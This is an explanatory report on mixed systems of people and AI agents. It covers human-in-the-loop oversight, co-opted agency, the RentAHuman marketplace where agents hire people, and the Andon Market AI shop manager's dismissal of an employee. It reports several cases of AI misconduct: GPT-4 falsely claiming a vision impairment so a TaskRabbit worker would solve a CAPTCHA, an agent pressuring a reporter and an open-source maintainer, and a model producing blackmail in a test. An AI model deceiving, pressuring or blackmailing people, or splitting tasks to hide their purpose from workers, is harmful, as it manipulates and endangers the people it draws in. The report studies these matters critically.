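# Hybrid systems of people and AI agents, and whether to keep a human in the loop

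## People and AI agents as parts of one system

A hybrid system is a set of people and AI agents whose combined actions produce an outcome that none of them produces alone. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as email, payments or code. Hybrid systems range from one programmer with a coding assistant to benefits offices and delivery platforms, where work passes between thousands of people and many programs. Writers on these systems often disagree about whether a person should have to approve the software's decisions, and whether the combined system can do serious harm even when no single part of it looks dangerous.

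An invented example introduces the terms. A policyholder claims the cost of a knee operation from her insurer. A statistical model gives the claim a score of 0.81, its estimate of the chance that the policy does not cover the treatment. Management has ruled that any claim scoring above 0.7 is to be prepared for refusal. An AI agent therefore opens the file, emails the hospital for a missing scan report, compares the treatment with the policy wording, drafts a refusal letter and places it in a queue. A doctor on the insurer's staff reads the draft and clicks "approve". The next morning a call-centre worker phones the policyholder to tell her that the claim has been refused.

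The scoring model is not an agent. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, exclude from agency systems that only predict and categorise, such as software that recognises handwritten digits, because they take no further action. The drafting program is an agent because it detected that a document was missing and retrieved it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, similarly distinguish agents from chatbots. A chatbot produces a single output in response to a query, while an agent carries out many steps that nobody programmed explicitly.

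If the insurer splits the drafting work between an agent that fetches records, another that reads policies and an orchestrating agent that gives both their tasks, it has a multi-agent system: several AI agents that divide a job and pass messages. Mitchell and colleagues note that such systems can fail when one agent does not pass on something another needs. When the system also includes the doctor and the call-centre worker, it is a hybrid one, and the same failure can affect people. The doctor cannot weigh a scan report that the agent never attached. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call these composites "centaurs" and describe several forms they can take. One person may direct many agents, one AI may serve many people, or many of each may work together in groupings that change during the day.

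Agency is a person's capacity to form ends, choose among real options and change what happens by choosing. Chai and Railton use the word more widely, dividing agency into seven capacities (representing the world, having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning, and doing all this without outside control). They treat each as a matter of degree, so a robot vacuum cleaner has a little agency and an adult human has a great deal. They also extend the term to organised groups, which raises the question of whether the insurer as a whole has goals of its own, a form of collective agency. Treating agency as a matter of degree also helps describe the people in the system. The call-centre worker reads the caller's mood, picks her tone and plans her shift, but her choices cannot affect whether the insurer pays for the knee.

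### Acting, deciding, authority and blame

In a one-clerk office, the clerk decides whether to refuse, writes the refusal, has the authority to issue it and answers for it afterwards. At the insurer, no single person or agent has all four roles.

The agent and the call-centre worker carry out most of the actions. One can test who decides by varying a participant's judgement and seeing whether the outcome changes. If the doctor reads every file and sends back one in ten, she decides at least some of the cases. If she approves every file in four seconds, the score and the threshold determine the outcome, and the manager who set the threshold at 0.7 decided the knee claim months earlier without seeing it. The doctor has the authority in both cases, because under the insurer's rules a refusal is valid only with her approval. The policyholder blames whoever they can reach, first whoever they speak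 to on the phone and later whoever is named on the letter.

Much of the technical literature approaches systems of people and AI agents through delegation. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that delegation involves both dividing up a job and transferring authority, responsibility and accountability. These three can be separated. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes digital credentials that record authority and accountability separately. In its example, Alice allows her trading agent to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The agent's authority expires when the period ends, but Alice remains its accountable owner.

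The power to decide is harder to define with a credential. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that people give agents vague instructions in ordinary language. The agents have to interpret these instructions, which gives them discretion over how they carry out the task. An insurer that tells its agent to "explain the refusal" lets the agent choose the grounds, though the insurer may have meant to delegate only the writing.

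People seem to care about these differences. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), study participants made distinct judgements about how much work an AI should do, how closely people should stay involved, how far the AI should lead and who should have authority over consequential decisions. This is evidence of what users want from an agent they would run themselves, but not of what arrangement a policyholder or an employee gets.

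Chai and Railton expect responsibility for AI assistants and similar services to rest for now with either the producer or the user, and they concede that this works badly when neither was at fault for a harm. The insurer example raises a further difficulty, because the doctor did not build the agent and is its user only in the sense that her employer gave it to her.

### In, on and out of the loop

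The standard terms for a person's position in such a system are spatial, and asking what happens if the person does nothing makes them precise.

Suppose the doctor goes home ill at noon. If the refusal letter waits in the queue until she or a colleague approves it, the system has a human in the loop, which means an automated decision takes effect only after a person approves it. If the software sends every letter at five o'clock unless she stops it, she is a human on the loop, who watches and can intervene while the system acts by itself. If the software sends each letter as soon as the agent finishes it, she is out of the loop. In the last two cases the letter goes out even though she is absent, so to tell them apart we have to ask whether she could have stopped it if she had stayed.

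*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives the most careful version of this distinction. A person is in the loop if the process cannot yield an effective decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process yields a decision by default, but they could step in to prevent, modify or override it. Baum and Laux compare the first position to a gate and the second to a switch. An influential older scale of automation puts "executes if the human approves" and "allows the human a limited time to veto" on neighbouring steps, as though they differed only slightly in degree of automation. Baum and Laux object that the person's causal role is different in kind. The example of the sick doctor supports this, because her absence holds up every refusal if her approval is required but lets every refusal through if she only has a veto.

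A gate does not make inaction harmless, though. The policyholder whose letter sits in the queue has no money for her operation either.

Organisations have a reason to prefer the switch. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) describes the on-the-loop position as supervisory control and credits it with scale and efficiency, because work no longer stops for each approval. But a person can use the switch only if there is time to reach it. Baum and Laux describe a car that brakes by itself in an emergency, too fast for anyone inside to correct. The driver may have adjusted the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand, and a manager at the insurer may read a monthly report and lower the threshold. Baum and Laux count both people as on the loop because both correct the process. Neither can change the particular decision, so the manager is out of the loop on this knee claim.

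So "there is a human in the loop" means little unless one specifies which decision. The doctor is in the loop for refusals but not for choosing the threshold, which determines which claims she sees. If the insurer automatically pays claims that score below 0.7, she is not in the loop for those either. The insurer could truthfully announce that a doctor approves every refusal and not mention the decisions she has no part in.

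Usage also varies between fields. Mitchell and colleagues trace "human in the loop" to three sources: aviation, where the person is there to prevent harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises an action; and machine learning, where the person's responses become training data. A user who clicks "approve" in an AI agent may be doing all three while also trying to finish their own work. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (2026) uses the phrase for an AI that works autonomously and passes only exceptions and low-confidence cases to a person. It contrasts this with "AI in the loop", where the human planner remains the main actor and the software assists. By the test of what happens if the person does nothing, the person who receives the exceptions is in the loop for cases that cannot proceed without an answer, but not for cases the software never passes on.

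The test also doesn't measure the quality of the review. A doctor who approves letters without reading them is still in the loop, because they can't go out until she approves them. Her review is nominal oversight, which exists formally but changes no outcomes. Effective oversight requires someone with the information, time, skill, authority and incentive to change outcomes.

### Replaced and co-opted agency

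Replaced agency occurs when software makes a decision or performs a task that a person used to handle. Before the insurer bought its agent, a claims handler read each file and wrote each letter, and the software now does both. People can also choose to be replaced in this way. Chai and Railton imagine a household assistant that shops, answers email and helps the children with their homework, at least as well as its owner would. The owner gains time but may lose the skills, and with them the confidence to question what the assistant does.

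In co-opted agency, by contrast, the person still acts and chooses, but the choices serve ends set by the system that the person does not know or cannot affect. A ride-hailing driver steers, picks his lane and may turn down a fare, but as Tomašev and colleagues describe, the management software allocates and sequences jobs, sets performance measures and enforces norms of behaviour. If the company wants more cars waiting in one district to shorten pick-up times, the driver's choices serve that target whether or not he has heard of it. Tomašev and colleagues cite a growing body of research that links such software to worse jobs, stress and health risks. That research concerns drivers' welfare, not whether their choices are still their own, and the agency of a well-paid, contented driver could also be co-opted.

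Taking instructions from software does not by itself mean that a person's agency has been co-opted. Chai and Railton describe "smart glasses" that watch a task through a camera and tell the wearer what to do next, while the wearer does all the physical work. Someone who wears them to mend her own boiler has chosen the goal and can take them off. If a warehouse worker wears the same glasses, with her pace set to a target she has never seen, she and the software divide the work in the same way, but someone else has chosen the goal. People in ordinary jobs also work toward goals they did not choose, so a test of co-opted agency has to consider what the worker knows and what she can refuse or change.

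Both conditions can occur in one system. The insurer's agent replaced the claims handler, while the doctor kept her job. Suppose she believes that she is screening out treatments with no medical basis. If management chose 0.7 because it yields a refusal rate that fits the budget, she is giving medical approval to a financial target, even though her medical judgement is honest.

### Cogs and coordinators

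The worry that organisations turn people into parts is much older than AI. In a 1909 debate in Vienna, translated as *Max Weber on Social "Bureaucratization"*, the sociologist Max Weber complained that rational calculation was making every worker "a small cog in this machine", left asking only how to become a bigger cog. In *Economy and Society*, published after his death, he described the official as part of a mechanism that normally only the very top can start or stop. The mechanism works for anyone who gains control of it, so an occupying army need only replace the senior officials. Weber also denied that being indispensable gives a group power, since slaves were indispensable to the economies that relied on them. The same applies to the human in the loop. A rule that requires a doctor's approval makes her necessary, but it gives her power only if she can withhold approval without serious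 consequences for herself.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, made the point more starkly in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954). He wrote that when an organisation uses people "as cogs and levers and rods", it matters little that they are flesh and blood, and that whatever serves as an element in a machine "is in fact an element in the machine". He counted bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations as machines. Baum and Laux reach a similar conclusion, without the moral alarm, that a person a process needs in order to run is, in that role, part of its operation and not its overseer, even if the same person also has the job of overseeing it.

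Evans and colleagues recommend the kind of institution Weber dreaded. They observe that a court works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them, and they want institutions of people and AI agents built the same way, with agents that check one another's power. They accept that some participants will not understand the whole system, and give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the economy. Wiener would find this example more troubling. He held that people who hand a decision to a machine remain responsible for it, and it is hard to see how the scribe could answer for a system he does not understand.

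Wiener feared the people who would use computers to control everyone else. He thought the computers of his day were far too crude to take charge themselves. He knew Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, in which machines that cannot act on their own conquer mankind by using people as subordinate organs, but he took this idea as a figure of speech.

It now describes some workplaces, at least in who assigns the work. In the organisations Weber and Wiener had in mind, people coordinated the work, even if the jobs below them were mechanical. Software can now coordinate it too. Tomašev and colleagues treat delegation from an AI agent to a human as a standard case, alongside delegation from human to AI and from AI to AI. Ride-hailing platforms have worked this way for years within a narrow range of tasks. AI agents extend the arrangement to work that nobody has reduced to a routine when they can interpret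 a loosely worded goal, break it into parts and choose who or what should do each part.

Suppose the insurer gives the agent its queue of claims and tells it to clear the backlog by Friday. Six doctors review the claims. The agent finds in their records that one doctor approves claims faster than the others, so it sends her the disputed ones. No manager made that decision, and she may never learn why her queue grew.

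## How AI agents draw people in

The doctor and the call-centre worker already worked for the insurer when it bought its agent. An agent that needs someone from outside the organisation has to recruit them by paying, persuading or pressuring them. Payment is the best documented of these methods, because researchers can read the listings on a marketplace that has let AI agents hire people since February 2026.

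### Hiring through RentAHuman

Alexander Liteplo, a software engineer, and his cofounder Patricia Tani launched the marketplace, RentAHuman, in early February. According to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), it looks like a bare-bones version of freelance sites such as Fiverr and Upwork. Unlike those sites, it was built for AI agents to use. They can connect through an API, a set of commands that one program sends to another, or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving AI agents access to outside services. A connected agent can hire a person in much the same way as it checks a calendar or runs a web search.

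Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp* reproduces the platform's instructions for agents, which include the example of an agent trying to hire someone to collect a package from a post office for $35. The agent first needs an account. It can register itself with a name and an email address, with no person involved, or generate a short code that its operator (the person or company running it) enters on the site to link the two. It then searches the workers' profiles by skill, name and hourly rate. It can write to one worker directly or post the job for anyone to apply, giving a title, a description, the estimated hours, a price and a number of places between 1 and 500. The platform can notify the agent's software when somebody applies. The agent reads the applications and accepts one.

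The platform holds the money in escrow until the poster approves the work. The worker fetches the package and sends the proof the poster specified, often a photograph. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* tells customers to compare the evidence with the task before they release the payment. If the poster is unhappy, they can open a dispute, which freezes the money until the platform's staff decide. If a job was offered to one named worker and the poster does nothing, the platform pays the worker automatically. In the example that Pkg Stats reproduces, this happens two days after the deadline.

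A person may still have to act at the payment step. An agent with a standard account receives a link to a checkout page, where the operator pays to confirm, according to the instructions for booking a worker's services. The operator is then in the loop for spending, but not for choosing the worker or wording the task. Larger customers with enterprise accounts skip the checkout and pay after confirming that the work is complete. An operator can also let the agent pay by giving it a credit card, as *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) assumes in its account of agents that hire people. At the launch, The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* described payment in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies pegged to an ordinary currency, which software with its own wallet can send without a checkout page.

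### Who is hiring

The first systematic look at the site came within three weeks. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded all the public listings on 20 February and found 303, with places for 12,049 workers. One listing can offer hundreds of places, for instance to people who will each follow the same social media account for a dollar. The median price was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the listings offered less than $10.

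Of the 303 listings, 99 (32.7%) came through what Mehta and Deshkumar call programmatic channels, 52 through the API and 47 through MCP. These figures count the channel used, so the share posted by AI agents could be lower or higher. A person can write a short script that posts through the API, or approve every message sent over an MCP connection. A program that controls a web browser, meanwhile, would look like a human visitor.

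Mehta and Deshkumar therefore looked for signs of automation. One account posted 20 jobs under three display names, with a median gap of 28 seconds. Some posters told workers to send their results to an address that works only on the poster's own computer, a mistake that a program is more likely to make than a person. These signs are good evidence that software posted the jobs, but weaker evidence that it decided what to post, because a person could write twenty tasks in a spreadsheet and have a script upload them.

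One of Mehta and Deshkumar's examples shows how hard it is to tell how far a person is involved. An account named "Clawdia", connected through MCP, wanted a worker to bring a specific item to a specific person in Barcelona at an exact time. Mehta and Deshkumar treat this as a complete path from software to the physical world, with no apparent human review. Krook quotes what seems to be the same listing, in which an agent asks someone to meet "my human David" at the door of a club with a cold Pepsi. The agent may well have written the listing and managed the errand, but the errand was for David, who had to be there to meet the worker.

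Workers had even less information than the researchers about who was behind a listing. The platform's data included a field for the type of poster, but it read "human" for 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that came through programmatic channels. Applicants could not tell from this field whether a person, an AI agent or a simple script would be giving them instructions.

The labels had become more varied by 31 May, when YeckehZaare (2026) collected 981 listings for *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Removing advertisements and other posts that offered no task left 779, of which 676 carried a human label, 72 an agent or bot label, and 31 the label "other". Users or the platform assign these labels, which can't be checked from the public data. In *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), Liteplo says that people who run or use agents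 post most of the listings. The article also describes a worker who stood in a Budapest square for two hours, for $70, holding a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job", although the artist Peter Weiler had placed the offer to try out the site.

### What the workers have to do

YeckehZaare examined what a worker must do and reveal to get paid. Two coders read every listing independently, and a third settled disagreements and reviewed doubtful cases. Of the 779 tasks, 48.5% required some action in the physical world. That is a modest share for a site whose slogan is "physical labor for AI". Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* introduces the site as a place to hire people for deliveries, photographs and attendance at events. In 30.9% of the listings the poster wanted proof of the worker's identity, and in 19.4% the worker had to supply work or evidence,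 or be available, on several occasions. The advertised price does not reflect any of this, and a worker might accept a $10 job before considering whether to send a picture of her passport to a stranger or a program.

YeckehZaare found that 75.0% of the 72 listings labelled as coming from agents or bots involved physical action, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55.3% of those labelled human. He calls this difference a hypothesis for a later study. That caution is warranted because he chose the three features after seeing the data, and the 72 listings came from only 20 displayed names, so a few busy posters could have produced the whole difference. Research fieldwork, which usually requires going somewhere, also made up 41.7% of the agent and bot listings (30 of 72) but only 7.8% of the human ones. When he left fieldwork out, the remaining difference was small enough to be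 due to chance. The two groups also scored almost the same on his overall measure of how much a listing demands.

Some of the jobs were abusive. Mehta and Deshkumar found offers that involved committing fraud with accounts, identities and referral schemes, manipulating social media, helping to get past login checks, or gathering information about places or people. They wrote seven simple screening rules, which flagged 52 of the 303 listings, one of them wrongly. The rules would probably do worse on new listings, because the two researchers tested them on the same 303 listings they had labelled before writing them. A poster who knew the rules could also reword a job to avoid them.

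Online marketplaces had this kind of work before AI agents used them. Mehta and Deshkumar cite older research which found that about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, a site for human customers, involved abuse. They worry that RentAHuman makes recruiting easier. Someone who once had to find an accomplice on a hidden forum and win their trust can now have a program advertise on the open web and let the platform handle payment.

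### Many sign-ups, little work

RentAHuman's publicity focuses on the number of people available for hire. Liteplo claimed 10,000 users within 48 hours of the launch, and his profile on *RentAHuman*, a page by Y Combinator, which backed the company, says it had 500,000 after two weeks. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that the platform counted more than 776,000 by July, and the platform's home page later claimed over 787,000 profiles. None of these figures measures how many people got work.

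Mehta and Deshkumar's data suggest that few did, at least in the first weeks. At the time, the platform reported 539,000 registered workers, or about 45 for every place on offer. Posters had filled 295 of the 12,049 places, roughly 2.4%, though another of Mehta and Deshkumar's tables gives 0.8%. The true figure is also uncertain because 35 of the 37 jobs that posters had marked as completed showed no filled place. Either the posters closed them without hiring anyone, as Mehta and Deshkumar suspect, or the site did not keep its count properly.

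One of the two researchers tried a job himself, applying to follow an Instagram page. He followed it and sent a screenshot as proof, but the poster never accepted his application or paid him. Escrow did not protect him, because it covers only workers whom the poster has accepted.

Reece Rogers, a reporter for *WIRED*, fared no better, earning nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. He offered himself at $5 an hour, but no agent contacted him. He then applied for jobs, and heard nothing back about one that offered $10 to listen to a podcast and post about it. Of the 779 tasks in YeckehZaare's sample from May, posters had cancelled 404. By October the site had some paid work, but Pérez Colomé still judged its success to be symbolic.

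The company's Y Combinator page mentions more ambitious projects, including data collection for robotics firms and an AI-managed laundromat. The laundromat sounds closer to Andon Market, a shop with an AI manager, than to a ten-minute errand. These are the company's own descriptions, and for now RentAHuman is better evidence that an agent can hire a stranger, and that many strangers are willing, than that agents often do it.

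### How splitting a task hides its purpose

A worker in Porto accepted €9 to walk slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and record a video. The worker completed the task without needing to know its purpose. Pérez Colomé found no explanation for the task, which may have been an experiment, a joke or data collection.

This becomes more serious when several tasks are parts of one plan. Suppose the insurer's agent is trying to reduce doubtful claims, and the policyholder with the bad knee is on its list. It pays one person $10 to photograph the steps outside her building, a second to ask the local tennis club who entered the spring tournament, and a third to film the street on a Saturday morning. The photographer may think the job is for a property survey. Each errand is ordinary and probably legal, but together they put the woman under surveillance. All three people chose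 to take the job but cannot see the purpose it serves, which is the condition that defines co-opted agency.

An agent can leave workers unaware of a job's purpose without intending to deceive them. Agents handle any large job by breaking it into parts and giving each part to whoever can do it. They tell each worker what to do but leave out the purpose, because the worker doesn't need it. Large organisations have always worked partly in this way, but their employees talk to each other, know which organisation they work for and stay long enough to become suspicious. Three strangers who each work for an hour have none of these chances to work out the purpose. A poster who wants to hide the purpose can use the same procedure. Mehta and Deshkumar describe a possible scheme in which two workers carry out different halves of a fraud without knowing that the other exists.

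Mehta and Deshkumar propose, among other remedies, requiring the platform to disclose whether a person or an agent posted a job. That would not tell the photographer why anyone wants a picture of those steps. The poster would also have to state the purpose of the whole job, and the platform would need a way to check whether the statement was true.

English law calls a person who unknowingly carries out part of a crime an "innocent agent", though "innocent intermediary" is clearer in a report about AI agents. Krook recounts the old case of Saunders, who gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some of it and passed the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but not his wife, because she did not know about the poison. The law treats the person who acts in ignorance as an instrument and holds whoever used them responsible.

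A worker's liability depends on what she knew. Someone who collects a package in good faith is unlikely to be liable, but someone who suspects a crime and deliberately avoids asking may be guilty, since courts can treat wilful ignorance as knowledge. These cases will be hard to tell apart on a site where posters routinely leave out a task's purpose, because a missing explanation there is no reason for suspicion.

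Responsibility is hard to pass up from the people who carried out a crime when nobody above them intended it. Saunders knew the apple was poisoned. But suppose a user tells an agent to make money, and the agent sets up an illegal scheme and hires people to run it. The workers did not know they were helping with a crime, the user did not intend it, and the developer did not foresee it. The agent cannot be guilty either, because the law does not recognise it as a person with intentions. Krook goes through five such scenarios and asks in each whether the user, the agent, the developer and the worker would be liable. Of the 20 answers, 1 is a clear yes, 10 depend on what the person knew or intended or on whether they were negligent, and 9 are no or close to it. Five of those nine are for the agent itself, which no court can convict in any scenario, and the one clear yes is for a criminal who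 uses an agent on purpose, which may be the most common case, so the count is less alarming than it first appears.

Krook would close the gap partly by making users and workers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of intent, where the risk is common knowledge. This seems reasonable for users, since they start the agent and can limit what it may do. It is harder to defend for workers, who know the least about the job and may earn $25 from it. Krook observes that when the user is anonymous, the worker may be the only person the police can identify, which gives the police a strong incentive to pursue her.

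### Persuasion

The best-known early case of an AI model recruiting a person involved both payment and a lie. In a safety test before GPT-4's release, described in OpenAI's March 2023 system card, the model asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a picture puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The worker asked, half joking, whether he was talking to a robot. The model said it had a vision impairment and could not see the images, and he solved the puzzle. Researchers had set up the test and helped the model, so it didn't show that an agent could do this independently. It did show that a model could invent a plausible excuse when the truth might have stopped a worker from helping.

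Models have since become much more persuasive. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations matter more here than the debates, because an agent that needs help from people needs them to act, and people can say they have changed their minds without giving anything up. Still, a single donation is a small commitment, and the study did not test whether an AI system could talk somebody into weeks of unpaid work.

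Some people seem to have done such work without being deliberately recruited. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (September 2025), Adele Lopez collected accounts of chatbot users who had become attached to a persona, a character with its own name and manner that emerged over long conversations. Some of these users posted the persona's messages on Reddit and elsewhere, which the chatbot could not do itself. The messages included manifestos for the rights of AI systems and texts that other people could paste into their own chatbots to bring out a similar character.

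An AI persona can draw people in without planning to. Among millions of conversations, a few will produce text that moves users to share it, and other people then see the text that was shared. The result can look like a campaign even though nobody is running one.

It is unclear how common this is. Lopez searched specifically for such cases, so they don't show what share of all users is affected. Readers can't tell from a public post whether its author believes the message, is playing a game or wants attention, and sometimes they can't tell which sentences the person wrote. These accounts don't measure a trend, but they do describe how someone can become part of a hybrid system without a contract or payment, and may feel that the whole thing was their own idea.

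### Pressure

An agent that pressures someone makes it harmful or unpleasant for them to say no. The mildest form of pressure is persistence. During Rogers's two days on RentAHuman, an agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to the AI company Anthropic on behalf of a start-up. When he hesitated, The Decoder reports, the agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours and also emailed him. A human manager chasing a reluctant worker gets tired or embarrassed, or has other things to do, but an agent can send the eleventh message as easily as the first and chase a hundred people at once.

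The risk of losing pay also puts pressure on workers once they have started a job. After a worker has made the trip and taken the photograph, the poster decides whether the proof is good enough. If the poster asks for another picture or a copy of an identity card, the worker must comply or risk losing an afternoon's pay. Payment by default, as in the example of the job for a named worker, gives some of that power back to the worker, because the poster has to open a dispute to withhold the money.

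Threats are a harsher way of drawing people in. Krook cites an experiment in which an AI system threatened to reveal a person's affair. The company and the people in it were fictional, so the experiment shows that a model can produce blackmail in such a situation, but gives little evidence of how often agents try to blackmail real people.

In a case from August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had put pressure on the maintainer of an open-source project, but the maintainer refused. Maintainers, who are often volunteers, look after a program that anyone may use and decide which changes from outsiders go into it.

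A maintainer who refuses a change can usually keep it out of the project, because few other people can approve it, though the agent may still try one of them. A worker's refusal has less effect on RentAHuman, where the median listing in February had 29 applicants. If one of them turned down a job she disliked, the poster would usually still have had 28 others.

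## When a person's agency is co-opted

Someone who enters a hybrid system for money, out of conviction or under pressure may still pursue her own ends within it. A usable test for whether her agency is co-opted must require more than that her choices serve ends set by the system that she does not know or cannot affect. Taken literally, that condition covers almost everyone with a job. A hospital porter cannot affect the hospital's aims, but it would be odd to say that the hospital has taken over his agency.

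### A four-part test

A system co-opts a person's agency to the degree that:

1. the system sets the end that her choices serve;
2. she does not know this end, or could not endorse it if she did;
3. the system arranges her options so that her choice serves the end;
4. she cannot change the end by objecting.

This working definition is not a standard one, but it draws on philosophical work on autonomy, manipulation and domination. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), held that a person leads an autonomous life only if she has the mental abilities to form and carry out plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from other people's coercion and manipulation. The first three conditions of the test describe ways of losing that independence while keeping the mental abilities. The fourth comes from Philip Pettit, who argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that people can be unfree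 even when nobody interferes with them. A slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still dominated, because the master could change his mind and the slave could not stop him.

Each of the four conditions can be met to a greater or lesser degree, but strongly meeting three does not make up for not meeting the fourth at all. For example, someone who can change the goal by objecting to it helps set it, even if she learned of it late.

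A system that influences what people want could produce the approval it needs, so a person's endorsement should count only if she would still give it after learning what led her to it.

Coercion differs from co-optation because the victim usually knows what the other side wants. A driver with a gun to his head knows whose purpose he is serving. Deception, which requires a false belief, is one way to meet the second condition, but a system can also meet it by not telling the person the purpose. In ordinary employment, the employer sets the purpose and arranges the work, and few workers could change the firm's purpose by complaining. Employment differs from co-optation mainly because workers generally know what the firm does and can accept it.

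### Three cases

Suppose an AI agent pays a courier €30 to carry a sealed envelope from a locker to an office building. The envelope contains a stolen access card, which another hired person will use to get in. The courier picks his own route and could have turned the job down. But the plan determined the job's purpose, which he doesn't know and would reject if he did, and the agent let him choose only whether to carry the envelope. If he asks what is inside, the agent can drop him and hire the next applicant, which would be easy on RentAHuman. His agency is almost completely co-opted, though only for half an hour. The test measures how far a system has taken over a person's choices in a given activity, not how much of the person's life that activity fills.

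An engineer at a wind turbine company knows that the company wants to sell turbines at a profit, and she is happy to help. The company sets this goal and organises her work around it, and the board would not change course if she objected. Her agency is still not co-opted, because she knows the goal and accepts it. If the company also passes her calculations to a subsidiary that designs missiles, and she would never have agreed to that, then the same work is co-opted with respect to the missiles but not the turbines.

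The third case is harder to classify. A woman asks a chatbot whether she should leave her husband. It tells her to leave and drafts the message, which she sends. She chose the goal of settling the question herself, and the chatbot would probably have backed down if she had objected. Unless its maker or an advertiser has something to gain from her decision, the first and fourth conditions are barely met. Her case is closer to replaced agency, because software made a decision that she would otherwise have made. She may still have lost something important that the test does not measure well.

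### Andon Market

The best-documented case of an AI agent managing employees is Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, opened it on 1 April 2026. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. It then gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, $100,000, internet access, a credit card and instructions to open a shop and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, advertised jobs and held about 20 interviews by video call with its camera off. The people it hired are formally employees of Andon Labs and have guaranteed pay.

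Luna also wrote a staff handbook. According to Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a written warning, and further lateness could lead to shorter hours or dismissal. Luna then lost track of the handbook. An agent like Luna works from a limited amount of text at a time, and anything that drops out of that text doesn't affect its decisions until the agent looks it up again.

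One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to TechFeed, a Japanese summary of The Decoder's report, Luna formally logged six of these late arrivals and let the other eleven pass. One Sunday, the employee was working alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late. Mint reports that on another day the employee promised to be there at 10:45. Luna replied that this was no problem because the first hour was always quiet, and the employee clocked in at 11:08.

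Staff at Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and proposed a documented verbal warning. It advised against dismissal because no earlier formal step was on file, but offered to go further if the humans saw a reason to. The humans told Luna that formal conversations with the employee had already taken place. Luna went through the record again, concluded that the warnings had not worked and recommended dismissing the employee. Human staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

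On 14 August, Andon Labs announced what it called the first known case of an AI boss firing a human employee. The same day, TIME published *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026), which presented the case as an early glimpse of life under an AI boss. The firing seems to have happened earlier, since News Anyway describes a July incident as coming after it.

### Who decided?

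The humans had the authority. They employed the worker, reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. In April, Andon Labs had written that nobody's livelihood depended on an AI's judgement alone, adding "For now" (quoted in Blockchain News, 2026). Luna told Sherwood News that it had a lot of day-to-day autonomy but sent major decisions to a board for approval.

To judge who made a decision, one has to ask how the outcome would have changed without each participant, because the one with authority may not have been the one who decided. Without the humans' prompts, the employee would probably have kept the job, because Luna had excused the lateness for months. Without Luna, the employee would probably have lost it sooner. Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, said a human boss would have acted much earlier, and the lab's staff thought the dismissal was justified. By this test, the humans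 contributed more to the outcome than Luna did.

The accounts differ on what changed Luna's recommendation from a warning to dismissal. In Mint's version, Luna learned of the earlier conversations and then applied its own rule that lateness after a warning could end in dismissal. IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts* says that staff asked Luna to think more carefully about whether the worker suited the job. LobsterBlog, a critical commentary on TIME's report, argues that a manager asked a leading question and made clear that dismissal was the desired answer. Luna exercised some judgement if new information changed its recommendation, but if a hint did, the humans were using Luna to deliver a decision they had already made. Luna had offered to go further if they saw a reason, which fits both explanations.

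Nobody knows what would have happened if Luna had insisted on a warning. Petersson told Business Insider that the lab would step in if Luna did something illegal or unethical, and keeping an unreliable shop assistant is neither.

Andon Labs also replayed the situation with seven leading AI models. According to its announcement, reproduced in NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*, most would have made the same decision. This suggests that the dismissal was not a quirk of Claude Opus 4.8, the model Luna ran on. But if the other models received the same record and prompts, their agreement also suggests that these determined the answer. The comparison does not show whether any model would have raised the problem without being asked, which Luna failed to do.

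The lab's account calls for some caution. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, calls the shop a marketing tool for the company behind it, and "AI boss fires human" attracts more attention than "start-up dismisses shop assistant". However, Andon Labs did publish the details that undercut the first headline. In its post, quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), the lab describes the dismissal as a single event and admits that humans had to play a part in it.

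### What the shop's workers can change

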